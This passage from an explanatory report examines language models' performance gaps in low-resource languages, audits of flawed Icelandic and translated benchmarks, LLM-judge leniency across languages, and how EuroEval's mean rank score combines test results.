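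Beibitkhan (2026), in *Left Behind*, found a smaller drop for the leading models in Kazakh and Mongolian. He wrote 50 questions on facts, reasoning, technical terms and local culture, with human translations, and put them to eight models. Each answer could earn up to six points, two each for accuracy, fluency and completeness. On average, the models earned 90.7% of the points in English, 76.9% in Kazakh (13.8 percentage points lower than in English) and 74.0% in Mongolian (16.7 points lower).

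Aya Expanse accounts for much of that loss. Its developer trained it for wide language coverage, but its score fell from 82.3% in English to 15.7% in Kazakh and 4.7% in Mongolian. It often answered Kazakh questions in Kyrgyz, a related language, and answers in the wrong language got no points for fluency. Without Aya Expanse, the average losses shrink to about 6 and 8 points.

These averages combine two groups of models. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick scored an average of 4.0 points lower in Kazakh than in English, and 4.9 lower in Mongolian. The Chinese models Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2 dropped by 12.0 and 15.9 points, although they were only one point behind the first group in English. Beibitkhan reports results by group, so the spread within the first group is unknown.

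The eight models scored 87.5% overall for fluency in Mongolian. Aya Expanse earned so few points that the other seven must have averaged at least 98% for fluency, but only about 70% for accuracy. Their Mongolian nearly always read well, so a user could not have spotted wrong answers by looking for clumsy language.

Beibitkhan also asked the models to translate each question into English, answer it there and translate the answer back. This raised the scores of the two Chinese models by 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian, but the group with GPT-5.2 and Claude did about one point worse. Han and colleagues, however, found that models generally reasoned better in English. The results probably differ because the studies used different baselines. Han and colleagues told the models to reason in Lao or Burmese, whereas Beibitkhan's ordinary prompt required only that the answer be in Kazakh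 or Mongolian, so the models could already reason in English. This suggests that users of a leading model would do better to let it reason in English than to set up a translation procedure.

The study has one author and only 50 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much of the grading, including the grading of another Claude model's answers. A gap of a point or two between groups is weak evidence of a real difference.

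### Developers' own scores

Developers have acknowledged the drop for years. In 2024, Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3* stated that Claude models "perform less strongly on low-resource languages". The same year, OpenAI published results in five African languages in the GPT-4o system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. On one test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3 in English, 62.1 in Swahili, 26.1 in Hausa and 6.1 in Amharic. The newer GPT-4o mini scored 93.9 in English, 58.5 in Hausa and 42.7 in Amharic. The Amharic score rose 37 points and the English score 14, which still left a gap of 51 points.

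Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* gives each model's score in a language as a percentage of the same model's score in English. It describes relative performance as consistent across widely spoken and lower-resource languages. These percentages show how far a model's score drops from English, but they can mislead in comparisons between models. Suppose model A answers 90% of the questions correctly in English and 81% in Yoruba, while model B answers 70% and 67%. Model A keeps 90% of its English score and model B keeps 96%, so model B looks better for Yoruba even though it gets many more Yoruba questions wrong.

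In the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic included for the first time an evaluation of the accuracy gap between English and several low-resource languages. This helps users follow Anthropic's progress, but to compare companies, they would need each company to run the same test in the same languages and publish the plain scores.

### Which gaps are shrinking

The best evidence of change over time comes from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, August 2026), which found that newer models translate low-resource languages much better than older ones. The researchers tested 53 models, released between May 2024 and June 2026, in 30 languages. They work at RWS TrainAI, part of a language services company with a commercial interest in showing where models still need human linguists, and their finding runs against that interest.

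Their translation test is also a round trip, but through only one language at a time, so a low score can be traced to that language. The test uses the same English sentences for every language. Three LLM judges rate how much of the meaning survives on a scale from 1 to 5, which the researchers convert to a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a rating of 3, which means the core of the message is there but something substantial is missing or wrong, and 0.75 corresponds to a rating of 4, which means only minor details are lost. The main results use the 50 sentences that strong models found hardest.

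Across model releases, scores trend upward from 0.33 to 0.51 in the ten low-resource languages, which include Kinyarwanda, Tigrinya and Fijian. They trend upward from 0.82 to 0.85 in the nine high-resource languages, excluding English, which is used only as the source. The gap has therefore narrowed from 0.49 to 0.34, partly because the high-resource scores had little room to rise. The trend compares different models rather than following one, and few of them date from before 2025, so its starting point is uncertain.

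The best recent models score about 0.74 in the low-resource languages, far above the trend of 0.51. In the high-resource languages, no model could score more than 0.15 above the trend, because the maximum score is 1. The gap between the two groups of languages is shrinking, but the choice of model still matters much more in Kinyarwanda than in German.

Some languages also remain far behind, which the average does not show. Across all the models, German scores 0.88, while Fijian, Quechua and Guarani score about 0.3. Maltese reaches 0.74, although its share of web pages in Common Crawl is about the same as Kinyarwanda's. Burkert and colleagues suggest that being an official language of the European Union has helped Maltese, since official languages come with translated texts and long-term funding.

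Google's Flash models show a similar pattern. Between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the drop from English to the low-resource languages of Southeast Asia shrank from 7.7 to 6.2 points in reading and from 3.1 to 2.8 in maths, but grew slightly in summarising, from 0.7 to 1.2. The gap in reading is still noticeable, while simple maths has little room left for improvement.

*M-GATE* cannot show whether the gap between languages in grammar is shrinking, because its grammar scores can be compared only within a language. Linguists wrote separate sentences for each language, half of them with a mistake, and the model has to say whether a sentence contains one. One Finnish sentence, for example, uses *Thaimaaseen* for "to Thailand" instead of the correct *Thaimaahan*. A sentence qualified only if it fooled at least two of five test models, and the researchers then kept the 100 hardest for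 each language, so the difficulty of each set depends on the sentences its linguists wrote. Nearly all models do no better than guessing on the Japanese and Polish sentences, while most beat chance on the Kinyarwanda ones, but this does not show that models know Kinyarwanda better than Japanese.

The grammar scores are usable within a language, and in Nepali they have risen with newer releases. Scores are low in every language. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averages 0.36 and the median model −0.02. These low scores reflect the choice of sentences, since Gemini 3.1 Pro reaches 0.94 on ordinary mistakes. The models accept faulty sentences more often than they reject correct ones.

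The ranking of the models also changes with the task. OpenAI's GPT-5 family is among the best at translation but weak at grammar, while Mistral's models are among the weakest at translation but in the upper half for grammar. Across all the models, the rank correlation between the two tasks is 0.63. Someone who wants Icelandic letters translated may therefore need a different model from someone who wants them proofread.

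## How test questions for small languages are written and marked

A model's score in a small language depends partly on how good the questions are and how the answers are marked. Poor questions can lower every model's score, which makes a language gap look larger than it is. They can also favour some models and change the ranking. Icelandic is a good language for studying both effects because it has tests of every common kind: human and machine translations, questions written by a language model, older language data reused as tests, and problems from Icelandic competitions. It also has two leaderboards, one from EuroEval and one from Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company.

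### An audit of Icelandic tests

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10% of each of twelve Icelandic test sets, up to 250 items per set and 1,736 in all. Three of the researchers, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, labelled each item valid, flawed or severely flawed. Valid items had no important faults, flawed items had errors of spelling, grammar or vocabulary, and severely flawed items had wrong answers, poor machine translation or other serious faults.

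The table gives the results for eight of the sets. Krippendorff's alpha measures how much the annotators agree. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance.

| Test set | Origin | Items checked | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Human translation | 109 | 0.54 | None severely flawed |
| WikiQA-IS | Language model, with human correction | 200 | 0.54 | Mostly sound, some invalid items |
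| Belebele | Human translation, according to its makers | 90 | 0.49 | Surprisingly few valid |
| ARC, Miðeind's version | Machine translation | 112 | 0.61 | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
| MultiWikiQA | Language model, no correction | 250 | 0.71 | Under half valid |
| ARC, EuroEval's version | Machine translation | 112 | 0.39 | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
| MMLU | Machine translation | 28 | 0.31 | Under 10% valid |
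| HellaSwag | Machine translation | 250 | 0.22 | None valid |

Annotators agreed least on three of the machine-translated sets, so the exact percentages for those sets are uncertain. The finding that HellaSwag's items are flawed is more reliable than its low agreement score of 0.22 would imply, because annotators disagreed only about whether items were flawed or severely flawed, and none rated any item valid. The MMLU figure is at best a rough estimate because it is based on only 28 items.

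The annotators often knew which sets came from a machine, which may have made them stricter. Their labels also mix factual errors with clumsy language. A wrong answer in the key always distorts the score, but a model may well understand a badly translated question and answer it correctly. In a set where 37% of items are labelled severely flawed, fewer than 37% may therefore be impossible to answer.

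### How each kind of test goes wrong

Human translation is slow and expensive, but it produced the best result in the audit. Each WinoGrande item is a sentence with a blank and two options for filling it. According to Miðeind's *Icelandic LLM leaderboard*, people translated about 1,000 of these sentences and adapted them to Iceland.

Test makers who pay for human translation may still receive machine translation. The paper on Belebele, a reading test, states that fluent experts did all the work without machine translation. Ingimundarson and colleagues doubt this for Icelandic. In one question, all the answer options are countries or other political units, and the correct one is Turkey. The Icelandic version has *kalkúnn*, the bird, instead of *Tyrkland*, the country, a mistake no fluent translator would make.

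Translating test questions by machine is cheap and fast, and it gives every language the same questions. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) points out that this makes scores comparable across languages. But a translated test can be no better than the program that translated it, and these programs are weaker in small languages. In a 2024 translation contest, human translations from English into Icelandic scored 93.1 out of 100, compared with 81.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

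That same model translated both Icelandic versions of ARC, a set of American school science questions. One item in EuroEval's published version consists of the word *gös* ("gases") 399 times. Another leaves "bi-flagellate autotroph" in English. In Miðeind's version, the model replaced foreign names with Icelandic ones, so Louis Pasteur became Louis Guðmundsson in a question about making milk safer. Still, 55% of the items in Miðeind's version are valid, compared with 20% in EuroEval's. Since one model produced both, the difference probably comes from its instructions or from later corrections.

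Some tests are harder to translate than others. Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026), in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, examined five tests translated by DeepL into 20 European languages. They had three language models look for errors and accepted the majority's verdict. By this count, 72.6% of ARC items were free of errors, but only 19.3% of HellaSwag items were. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, and many of its answer options are sentence fragments, which DeepL handled badly. In 327 of its 10,042 items, an answer option was empty in at least one language. Items generally had fewer errors in Danish, Dutch or Swedish than in the Baltic languages, but error rates varied much more by test than by language.

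Language models may not be strict enough for this kind of check. Thellmann and colleagues also used a program that estimates translation quality. On MMLU, in all five languages compared, it gave DeepL's unedited text higher scores than a version that people had edited. Either DeepL did better than the editors or the program is biased towards machine phrasing. The researchers recommend using automatic checks to find the items that people most need to read, not to replace human readers.

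Test makers can also have a language model write new questions. For MultiWikiQA, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia articles in 306 languages, many of which have hardly any other tests. One Icelandic item comes with an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal and asks which couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal. The expected answer is Salvör's parents, but no Sigurjón appears in the article. An earlier quality check would have missed this error because the readers, who rated 150 of the Icelandic questions at 2.68 out of 3 for fluency, were told to ignore whether a question could be answered.

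Human correction greatly improves questions drafted by a model. *WikiQA-IS* (2025) describes 2,000 questions and answers that GPT-4 drafted from Icelandic Wikipedia articles and news. People then checked and corrected them, and the auditors found the corrected set much better than MultiWikiQA. Someone who speaks the language has to read all 2,000 items, but this is probably still less work than writing them.

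Reusing existing data costs little, and native speakers have usually written the text, but they wrote it for another purpose. ScaLA, a grammar test, takes sentences from an existing collection and makes wrong versions by deleting a word or swapping two neighbouring words. Most of the Icelandic sentences come from transcripts of parliamentary speeches. Some of the supposedly correct ones have the note *Forseti hringir* ("Speaker rings") in the middle, marking when the Speaker rang the bell. In another case, deleting the word for "bill" from "in this bill" left a correct Icelandic sentence labelled "wrong". ScaLA's makers checked a random sample of the corrupted sentences only in Danish.

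EuroEval also has a grammar test built from the Icelandic Error Corpus, a collection of proofread texts. The test counts a sentence as ungrammatical if a proofreader changed it, but in the sample of 250 items, 39 involved changes of style. A third reused set, NQiI, was meant to train programs that search for answers. One of its items pairs a question about the capital of Bolivia with an article about Kim Jong-Un.

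Exams originally written in a language avoid translation errors. *Icelandic Math Eval*, by Einarsson, Haraldsson and colleagues, collects 1,027 problems from Icelandic mathematics competitions held between 1984 and 2025. INCLUDE, the test of regional knowledge described above, draws on local exams in 44 languages. Questions from such exams can also cover topics on which accounts differ by region. EPFL's *Beyond translation* gives the example of why Alexander the Great burned Persepolis, which Greek and Persian accounts may explain differently.

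Exams exist only where schools or competitions use the language, which rules out most of the lowest-resource languages. The questions also differ between languages, so scores can be compared only within one language, as with Burkert and colleagues' grammar test. A more serious problem for someone choosing a model for Icelandic is that old exams are often online, so the answers may be in the model's training data.

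### Which sets count towards the leaderboards

The worst Icelandic sets do not affect EuroEval's ranking. EuroEval labels HellaSwag, MMLU, MultiWikiQA and its version of ARC "unofficial". According to EuroEval's *NEW DATASET GUIDE*, results from unofficial sets do not appear on the official leaderboard, and new sets should start with this label. But EuroEval's software can still run them, so their scores may appear in other publications.

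The official list is better but still has faults. In October 2025 it included WinoGrande, ScaLA, NQiI and a multiple-choice version of WikiQA-IS, for which a language model wrote the incorrect answer options. The auditors did not check this version of WikiQA-IS because nobody had published it. Miðeind leaves out HellaSwag, but its leaderboard includes Belebele and Miðeind's own translation of ARC.

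Whether a test set counts as official can depend on what else is available. According to its release notes, EuroEval made MultiWikiQA unofficial in every language except Portuguese, which had no official reading test at the time. In English, it replaced MMLU with questions from the *Life in the UK* test. Small languages will more often be in the same position as Portuguese, where the choice is between a doubtful test and no test.

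### Maths scores before and after correction

The clearest measurement of how bad questions and marking affect scores comes from maths. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on MGSM, a widely used set of 250 school problems professionally translated from English into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 95.2% in Swahili, but only 80.0% in French. Because far more text is available in French than in Swahili, the researchers suspected that the test was at fault.

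The program that extracted the final number from each answer caused part of the problem. It deleted all commas and treated a full stop as a decimal point, as in English. If a model followed the French convention, the program read "2.000" (two thousand) as 2 and a price of "18,00" as 1,800. It also failed to convert Bengali numerals, which the Gemma models often used. Correcting the extraction alone raised Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali from 45.2% to 86.4%.

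The other part was translation errors. In one German problem, "every second glass" had become "each additional glass". In another, the word "not" was missing from the question of how many girls are not in the scouts. The researchers also rewrote 22 of the English problems, most of them because they were ambiguous.

The table shows how the two corrections changed the French scores of five models.

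| Model | French, original | French, marking corrected | French, marking and questions corrected | English, both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.4 | 91.2 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.8 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 91.2 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 98.4 | 99.6 |

GPT-5's gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2 points, which is three problems out of 250. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each ended up with a gap of at most 2 points between their best and worst languages.

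The corrections also changed the comparison between models. In the original French results, GPT-5 ranked tenth of eleven, behind the smaller GPT-5 Nano and 11.2 points behind DeepSeek V3. Correcting the marking alone cut that 11.2-point gap to 1.2 points. Nearly all of DeepSeek's lead had come from how the two models wrote numbers, so a French user who trusted the original ranking would have rejected GPT-5 because of how it punctuated numbers.

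To correct the questions, Peter and colleagues looked for faulty translations among the problems that most strong models got wrong. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate these problems again and then checked whether models could solve them. If not, they repeated the process or reworded the English original. This procedure repairs real errors, but it could also replace a correct translation that models found difficult, so the small gaps that remain may be slightly smaller than the true ones. The corrected marking does not have this problem, because it left the questions and the models' answers unchanged.

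Some weaker models still had large gaps afterwards. GPT OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili. Gemma 3 12B scored 97.2% and 85.2%. Bad data had exaggerated the language gap for every model, but a good part of the gap was real for the smaller ones.

### American questions in other languages

Even a perfectly translated question can test the wrong knowledge for the people who speak the language. MMLU contains about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including US history, US law and US accounting. An Icelandic translation of the US law questions mainly tests a model's knowledge of US law, which is of little use to someone who needs advice on Icelandic law.

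Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, measured how common culture-bound questions are. They took 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and had at least three people read each one in English. A question counted as culture-bound if at least half of its readers decided that a correct answer required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect.

By this rule, 792 questions (28%) were culture-bound, with a share of 68% in the humanities but only 5% in medicine. Among the questions tied to a culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and nearly three-quarters of those required knowledge of the United States. Only 1.1% of the questions tied to a culture concerned African cultures.

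The resulting benchmark, Global MMLU, covers 42 languages and lets testers report scores on the culture-bound questions separately from those on the other 2,058. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on each group and compared those rankings with the ranking on all 2,850 questions. Models changed rank an average of 5.7 times per language on the culture-bound questions and 3.4 times on the others.

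It is unclear how much of this difference is due to culture. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full sample, so their ranking was bound to resemble the full ranking more closely. The culture-bound group is smaller, so chance affects its ranking more, and it consists mostly of humanities and social science questions. A model that is better at history than at chemistry would rank higher in that group even if all the history questions were about Iceland. The results do show that a model's rank on translated MMLU depends on the mix of subjects, which a user may not care about.

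Global MMLU has full human translations or professional corrections for 14 languages. Volunteers corrected part of the text in 11 more, and the other 16 have only machine translation. Of the 13 languages that Singh and colleagues class as low-resource, only Swahili and Yoruba are in the first group. Eight, including Hausa, Igbo and Somali, have only machine translation.

On the culture-bound questions in Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored markedly higher with machine translations than with human ones, while Aya Expanse 32B did about equally well with both. In French, models generally did better with the human translation. Singh and colleagues suggest that much of the Yoruba in the models' training data was itself machine-translated. Or machine translation may stay closer to the English wording, making the original question easier to recognise. In either case, a test in machine-translated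 Yoruba overstates how well GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet handle the Yoruba that people write.

### Language models as markers

Letters, summaries and explanations have no single correct wording, so testers often use an LLM judge to grade them. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) examined whether judges apply the same standard in every language. They used English requests and answers, along with professional translations into 22 other languages. The content was the same in every language, so an impartial judge would give the same scores.

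Four general-purpose models graded the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The average scores of the most and least generously graded languages differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points. Hindi and Hebrew were at the top, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. The researchers also tested four reward models, which are trained specifically to score answers. These tended to give higher scores to languages with a smaller share of web pages, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between score and share.

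Two other judges showed the same pattern. Scores ranged by about 0.6 points across languages with GPT-4.1-mini, and by up to 1.28 with Qwen3-32B on questions about safety. Zhou and colleagues found that reward models gave higher scores in languages where the text was harder for them to predict. Uncertainty about what good writing looks like in a language may therefore raise a judge's scores. It does not fully explain the pattern, because language still affected the scores after the researchers accounted for it.

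This leniency can hide a language gap. If a model's answers deserve an average of 4.2 in English and 3.8 in Hindi, and the judge adds 0.4 in Hindi, the model appears equally good in both. Beibitkhan's near-perfect fluency scores for Mongolian may be too high because a language model did much of the grading. Skorobogat and colleagues avoided the problem in their round-trip test by giving the judge only English text.

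Ranking models within one language is safer, because the order stays the same if the judge adds 0.4 to every model's Hindi score. In the study, the graders usually recognised the better of two answers more than 90% of the time, in small and large languages alike. But each pair contained one preferred and one rejected answer, and the answers of two leading models may be much closer in quality. None of the 23 languages had as little text available as Quechua or Tigrinya, in which a judge might have trouble understanding the answers.

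### What faulty questions do to a ranking

If some questions are impossible to answer and all models guess equally well on them, the gaps between models shrink but their order stays the same. A model's score is (1 − *u*)*p* + *ug*, where *u* is the share of unanswerable questions, *p* is the model's accuracy on the rest and *g* is the accuracy of guessing. The guessing term is the same for every model, so subtracting one score from another leaves the difference in *p* multiplied by 1 − *u*.

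Suppose model A answers 80% of sound questions correctly and model B answers 75%. If 40% of the questions on a four-option test are unanswerable and both models guess on those at random, A scores about 58% and B about 55%, so the true difference of 5 points shrinks to 3.

Chance can more easily reverse a smaller difference. If the two models' mistakes are independent, B would score higher by luck in about 0.4% of cases on a test with 1,000 sound questions. If 400 of the 1,000 questions are unanswerable, this rises to about 6%.

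Wrong answer keys distort comparisons between models more than unanswerable questions do, because they mark correct answers as mistakes. In a two-option test such as ScaLA, a true difference of 5 points between two models would fall to 4 if 10% of the sentences were mislabelled, and to 4.5 if 10% were impossible to judge. The better model would score lower than the weaker one only if more than half of the labels were wrong.

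The order can change much sooner if the faults favour a particular model. The table continues the example with 600 sound and 400 faulty questions.

| | Correct on sound questions | Correct on faulty questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, guessing on faulty questions | 480 | 100 | 58% |
| Model B, guessing on faulty questions | 450 | 100 | 55% |
| Model B, with an advantage on faulty questions | 450 | 160 | 61% |

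In the last row, model B overtakes a better model because it gets 40% of the faulty questions right instead of 25%. Any share above 32.5% would have the same effect.

Such an advantage could arise if B, or an earlier model from the same developer, translated or wrote the questions. B might interpret a strange Icelandic phrase correctly because it would have produced the same phrase, or its answer might match a wrong answer key because it makes the same mistake. An LLM judge from the same family could add to the advantage, since models tend to score their own writing higher. Singh and colleagues used Google Translate instead of a chatbot partly for this reason.

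The Icelandic tests give several developers a possible advantage of this kind. A Claude model translated both versions of ARC, a Gemini model wrote MultiWikiQA, and a GPT model drafted WikiQA-IS. The original method for WikiQA-IS also uses GPT-4o as the judge, although the test's makers report that its marks agree strongly with those of human graders. Ingimundarson and colleagues did not measure whether any of this changed the ranking. To find out, researchers could have models from different developers translate the same questions and then compare the rankings.

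Faulty questions matter more when the leading models have similar scores. Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, which uses a short version of Global MMLU, ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 93.2%, followed by two other Gemini models with 92.7% and 92.2%. If 2% of the questions have wrong answer keys, those questions could decide the order of all three. Google Translate produced the first draft of the questions in some languages, which might have helped Google's models. This is unlikely to be the main reason for their lead, since Gemini models also led the Sahara leaderboard for African languages.

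## How ScandEval and EuroEval turn answers into a ranking

A leaderboard's makers rank models in a language by combining each model's scores on separate tests. Even if the questions are sound and the marking is correct, the method they choose can change the order. EuroEval, formerly ScandEval, is a useful case because it covers Icelandic and Faroese as well as larger languages, and its makers have published their method step by step.

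### From ScandEval to EuroEval

ScandEval began as a way to compare encoder models for the Scandinavian languages. In *ScandEval*, Nielsen (2023) fine-tuned more than 100 models on four tasks and ranked them in Danish, Norwegian and Swedish. A model's score in a language was the average of its task scores, and its overall score was the average of its three language scores. A model from the National Library of Norway came first overall and second in both Danish and Swedish. In each language, a model from the corresponding country beat the large multilingual models.

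The software could also test Icelandic and Faroese, but Nielsen left them off the leaderboard after an experiment on transfer between related languages. He fine-tuned ten models, each trained on text in a single language, on the Scandinavian tests. Four of the languages were Danish, Norwegian, Swedish and Icelandic, and the other six, including English, Finnish and Arabic, were controls. If training on one language in a group improves results in the others, models from inside the group should clearly outscore models from outside it on the group's tests. This gap was clearest for the group of Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, and there was little transfer between these three languages and Icelandic and Faroese. The experiment used only one model per language, and no Faroese model existed at the time, but the results suggest that Danish text helps a model with Faroese less than the languages'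 common ancestry would imply.

In *Encoder vs Decoder* (2024), Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp added decoder models such as GPT-4 and three more languages (German, Dutch and English) to ScandEval. They also published leaderboards for Icelandic and Faroese and introduced a new scoring rule. By November 2024 the benchmark had grown from four tasks to seven, with the addition of summarising, world knowledge and common-sense reasoning, according to Nielsen's conference slides, *Evaluation of Language Models in the Generative Era* (2024).

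ScandEval had become EuroEval by spring 2025, and its founder now publishes as Dan Saattrup Smart. In October 2025, Ingimundarson and colleagues counted 18 European languages in the benchmark. At that time, the Icelandic leaderboard had one official test for each of the seven tasks, including a sentiment test, which Icelandic had lacked in the 2024 paper.

The scoring rule seems to have changed less than the tests. Nielsen's slides describe the same rule as the 2024 paper, and *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which presents a Polish open-weight model, gives EuroEval results on a scale where lower is better, as under that rule. But EuroEval's software changes quickly. PyPI, the main site for Python software, lists more than 20 releases between September 2025 and April 2026, when version 17.2.0 came out (*recent updates for EuroEval*, 2026). It is therefore worth checking how EuroEval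 now calculates a score before relying on it.

### A model's run through the Danish tests

Danish had tests for all four of the original tasks in 2024. The table shows what a decoder model had to do in each.

| Task | Danish test | What the model does | Solved examples in the prompt | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | DANSK | Lists the people, places and organisations in a sentence | 8 | 1,024 |
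| Sentiment | AngryTweets | Labels a tweet positive, neutral or negative | 12 | 2,048 |
| Grammatical acceptability | ScaLA | Decides whether a sentence is correct | 12 | 2,048 |
| Question answering | ScandiQA | Finds the answer to a question in a text | 4 | 2,048 |

The sentiment prompt opens with a Danish sentence explaining that tweets and their sentiment follow. The twelve solved examples come next, followed by a new tweet that the model has to label *positiv*, *neutral* or *negativ*. Nielsen and colleagues wanted as many examples as possible, but kept most prompts to about 1,000 tokens so as not to favour models with long context windows.

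The developers also tried to avoid penalising models for the form of their answers. In question answering, many models began with words such as "The answer is", which lowered their scores. Scores rose drastically when the prompt asked for an answer of at most three words. In named entity recognition, answers must be in JSON, a strict data format, so the software blocks any token that would make the JSON invalid.

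An encoder model is fine-tuned on 1,024 labelled examples before taking the same tests. Nielsen and colleagues treat the solved examples in a decoder's prompt as the counterpart of this training. The comparison is reasonable, but it favours encoders in one respect, because an encoder learns from 1,024 labelled tweets and a decoder sees only twelve. A user who has no labelled data can't get the encoder's result.

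The software runs every model on each test ten times. For each run, it picks new solved examples at random and redraws the test set by bootstrapping: it draws 2,048 times from the 2,048 tweets, putting each tweet back before the next draw. Some tweets are drawn more than once and others not at all, so a typical test set contains about 1,295 different tweets. If a model labels 70% of the tweets correctly, redrawing them gives its score a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point across runs.

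According to an early version of the ScandEval website, *A Scandinavian Natural Language Understanding Benchmark*, the software originally fine-tuned each model ten times and tested each result on ten versions of the test set, which gave 100 scores. The later method combines both sources of random variation in ten runs. In *Beyond statistical significance*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) found that researchers who consider only variation from the model or only variation from the data substantially underestimate how much scores would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment.

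Faults in the software affect all ten runs of a test, so repeating the test does not protect against them. EuroEval's release notes from 2025 describe several. Some reasoning models reached the limit of 8,192 tokens before they answered and returned empty answers, so the developers raised the limit to 32,768. One version of a program for running models produced artificially low scores. A prompt that listed the named-entity labels twice led some models to give wrong labels. Two scores on the same test may therefore differ because they come from different versions of the software.

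### Five requirements for a combined score

The ten runs give each model an average score on each test. Nielsen and colleagues set out five requirements for combining these averages into a single number:

- Task fairness: every task counts equally.
- Comparison: a model's scores in different languages are meaningfully comparable.
- Robustness: if two models do not differ significantly on a test, the combined score reflects this.
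- Magnitude preservation: a large difference on a test has a larger effect than a small one.
- Minimal change: adding a model to the leaderboard barely affects the scores of the others.

An invented example with three models and two tests shows why the usual methods fail. The last three columns give the scores combined in three different ways. Lower is better for the mean rank and the mean rank score.

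| | Sentiment | Question answering | Mean score | Mean rank | Mean rank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 68 | 76 | 72.0 | 2 | 1.93 |
| Model B | 67 | 81.5 | 74.3 | 2 | 1.14 |
| Model C | 45 | 82.5 | 63.8 | 2 | 1.88 |

The mean score puts A more than 8 points ahead of C, almost entirely because the sentiment scores are more spread out. A leads C by 23 points in sentiment and trails by 6.5 in question answering, but 6.5 points is the full range of scores on that test, from 76 to 82.5. The test with the widest spread therefore dominates the average, which violates task fairness. The mean also fails on comparison, because a mean of 72 in Danish and 65 in Icelandic may only show that the Icelandic tests are harder.

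The mean rank treats the tests equally but ignores the size of the differences between scores. A is first in sentiment and third in question answering, C is third in sentiment and first in question answering, and B is second in both, so all three have a mean rank of 2. In sentiment, B scores slightly below A and C scores far below B, but each gap counts as one place. The mean rank therefore does not preserve magnitude. It is also not robust, because a 1-point lead counts as a full place even if it is due to chance.

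### The mean rank score

Nielsen and colleagues' solution, the mean rank score, keeps the common scale of a ranking and also takes account of the size of the differences. For each test, the software sorts the models from best to worst and gives the best a rank score of 1. It then compares the next model with the best one in a one-tailed Welch's t-test, which estimates how likely so large a lead would be if the two models were really equally good. The test statistic is

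*t* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) / √(*s*₁²/10 + *s*₂²/10),

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two models' averages over the ten runs and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of their ten scores. The larger *t* is, the less likely the lead is to come from chance.

If the probability is 5% or more, the two models tie and share a rank score. If it is below 5%, the software divides the difference between their averages by the standard deviation of all the models' averages on that test, and adds the result to the rank score. It then compares the next model with the weaker of the two. After a tie, it keeps comparing with the first model of the tied group, according to the algorithm in the paper's appendix.

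If each model's ten sentiment scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, A's 1-point lead over B gives *t* = 1.12 and a probability of about 14%, so they tie and both get 1. The software then compares C with A, not with B. A's 23-point lead is clearly significant, and the standard deviation of the three models' scores (68, 67 and 45) is 13, so C gets 1 + 23/13 = 2.77.

Suppose the question-answering runs vary by only 1 point. C's 1-point lead over B gives *t* = 2.24 and a probability of about 2%, so the lead counts. The three averages have a standard deviation of 3.5. C gets 1, B gets 1 + 1/3.5 = 1.29, and A, 5.5 points below B, gets 1.29 + 5.5/3.5 = 2.86.

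A model's mean rank score is the average of its rank scores across the tests. Apart from ties, it equals 1 plus the model's average distance from the best model on each test, in standard deviations. B gets 1.14 because it is close to the best on both tests. C gets 1.88 and A gets 1.93 because each is among the best on one test and far behind on the other.

A model with a mean rank score of 1 in Faroese is the best, or tied for best, of the models tested on every Faroese test. It may still write poor Faroese, because the score measures only the distance from the best model.

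This also limits comparisons between languages, because each score measures a model's distance from the best models in that language. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* gives the model's score as 1.41 in Polish and 1.79 in German, and suggests that it does comparatively well in German because the two languages are similar. The German score would also be low if the leading models had a smaller lead in German.

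### What a small difference means

A difference of 0.01 between two mean rank scores is negligible. When the mean covers four tests, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations on just one of them is enough to produce it. That is about half a point if the standard deviation is 13, as in the sentiment example.

The significance test can produce larger differences than this from nearly identical results. If A led B by 1.5 points in sentiment instead of 1, they would still tie. At 1.6 points, the lead would be significant, and B's rank score would rise from 1 to about 1.12. Averaged over four tests, that extra 0.1-point lead would raise B's mean rank score by 0.03.

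Two models that would tie in a direct comparison can also get different rank scores. Suppose another model scores 66, 1 point below B. It would tie with B if the software compared the two, but the software compares it with A. That 2-point gap is significant, so the model gets a worse rank score than B, which got no penalty for being 1 point behind A.

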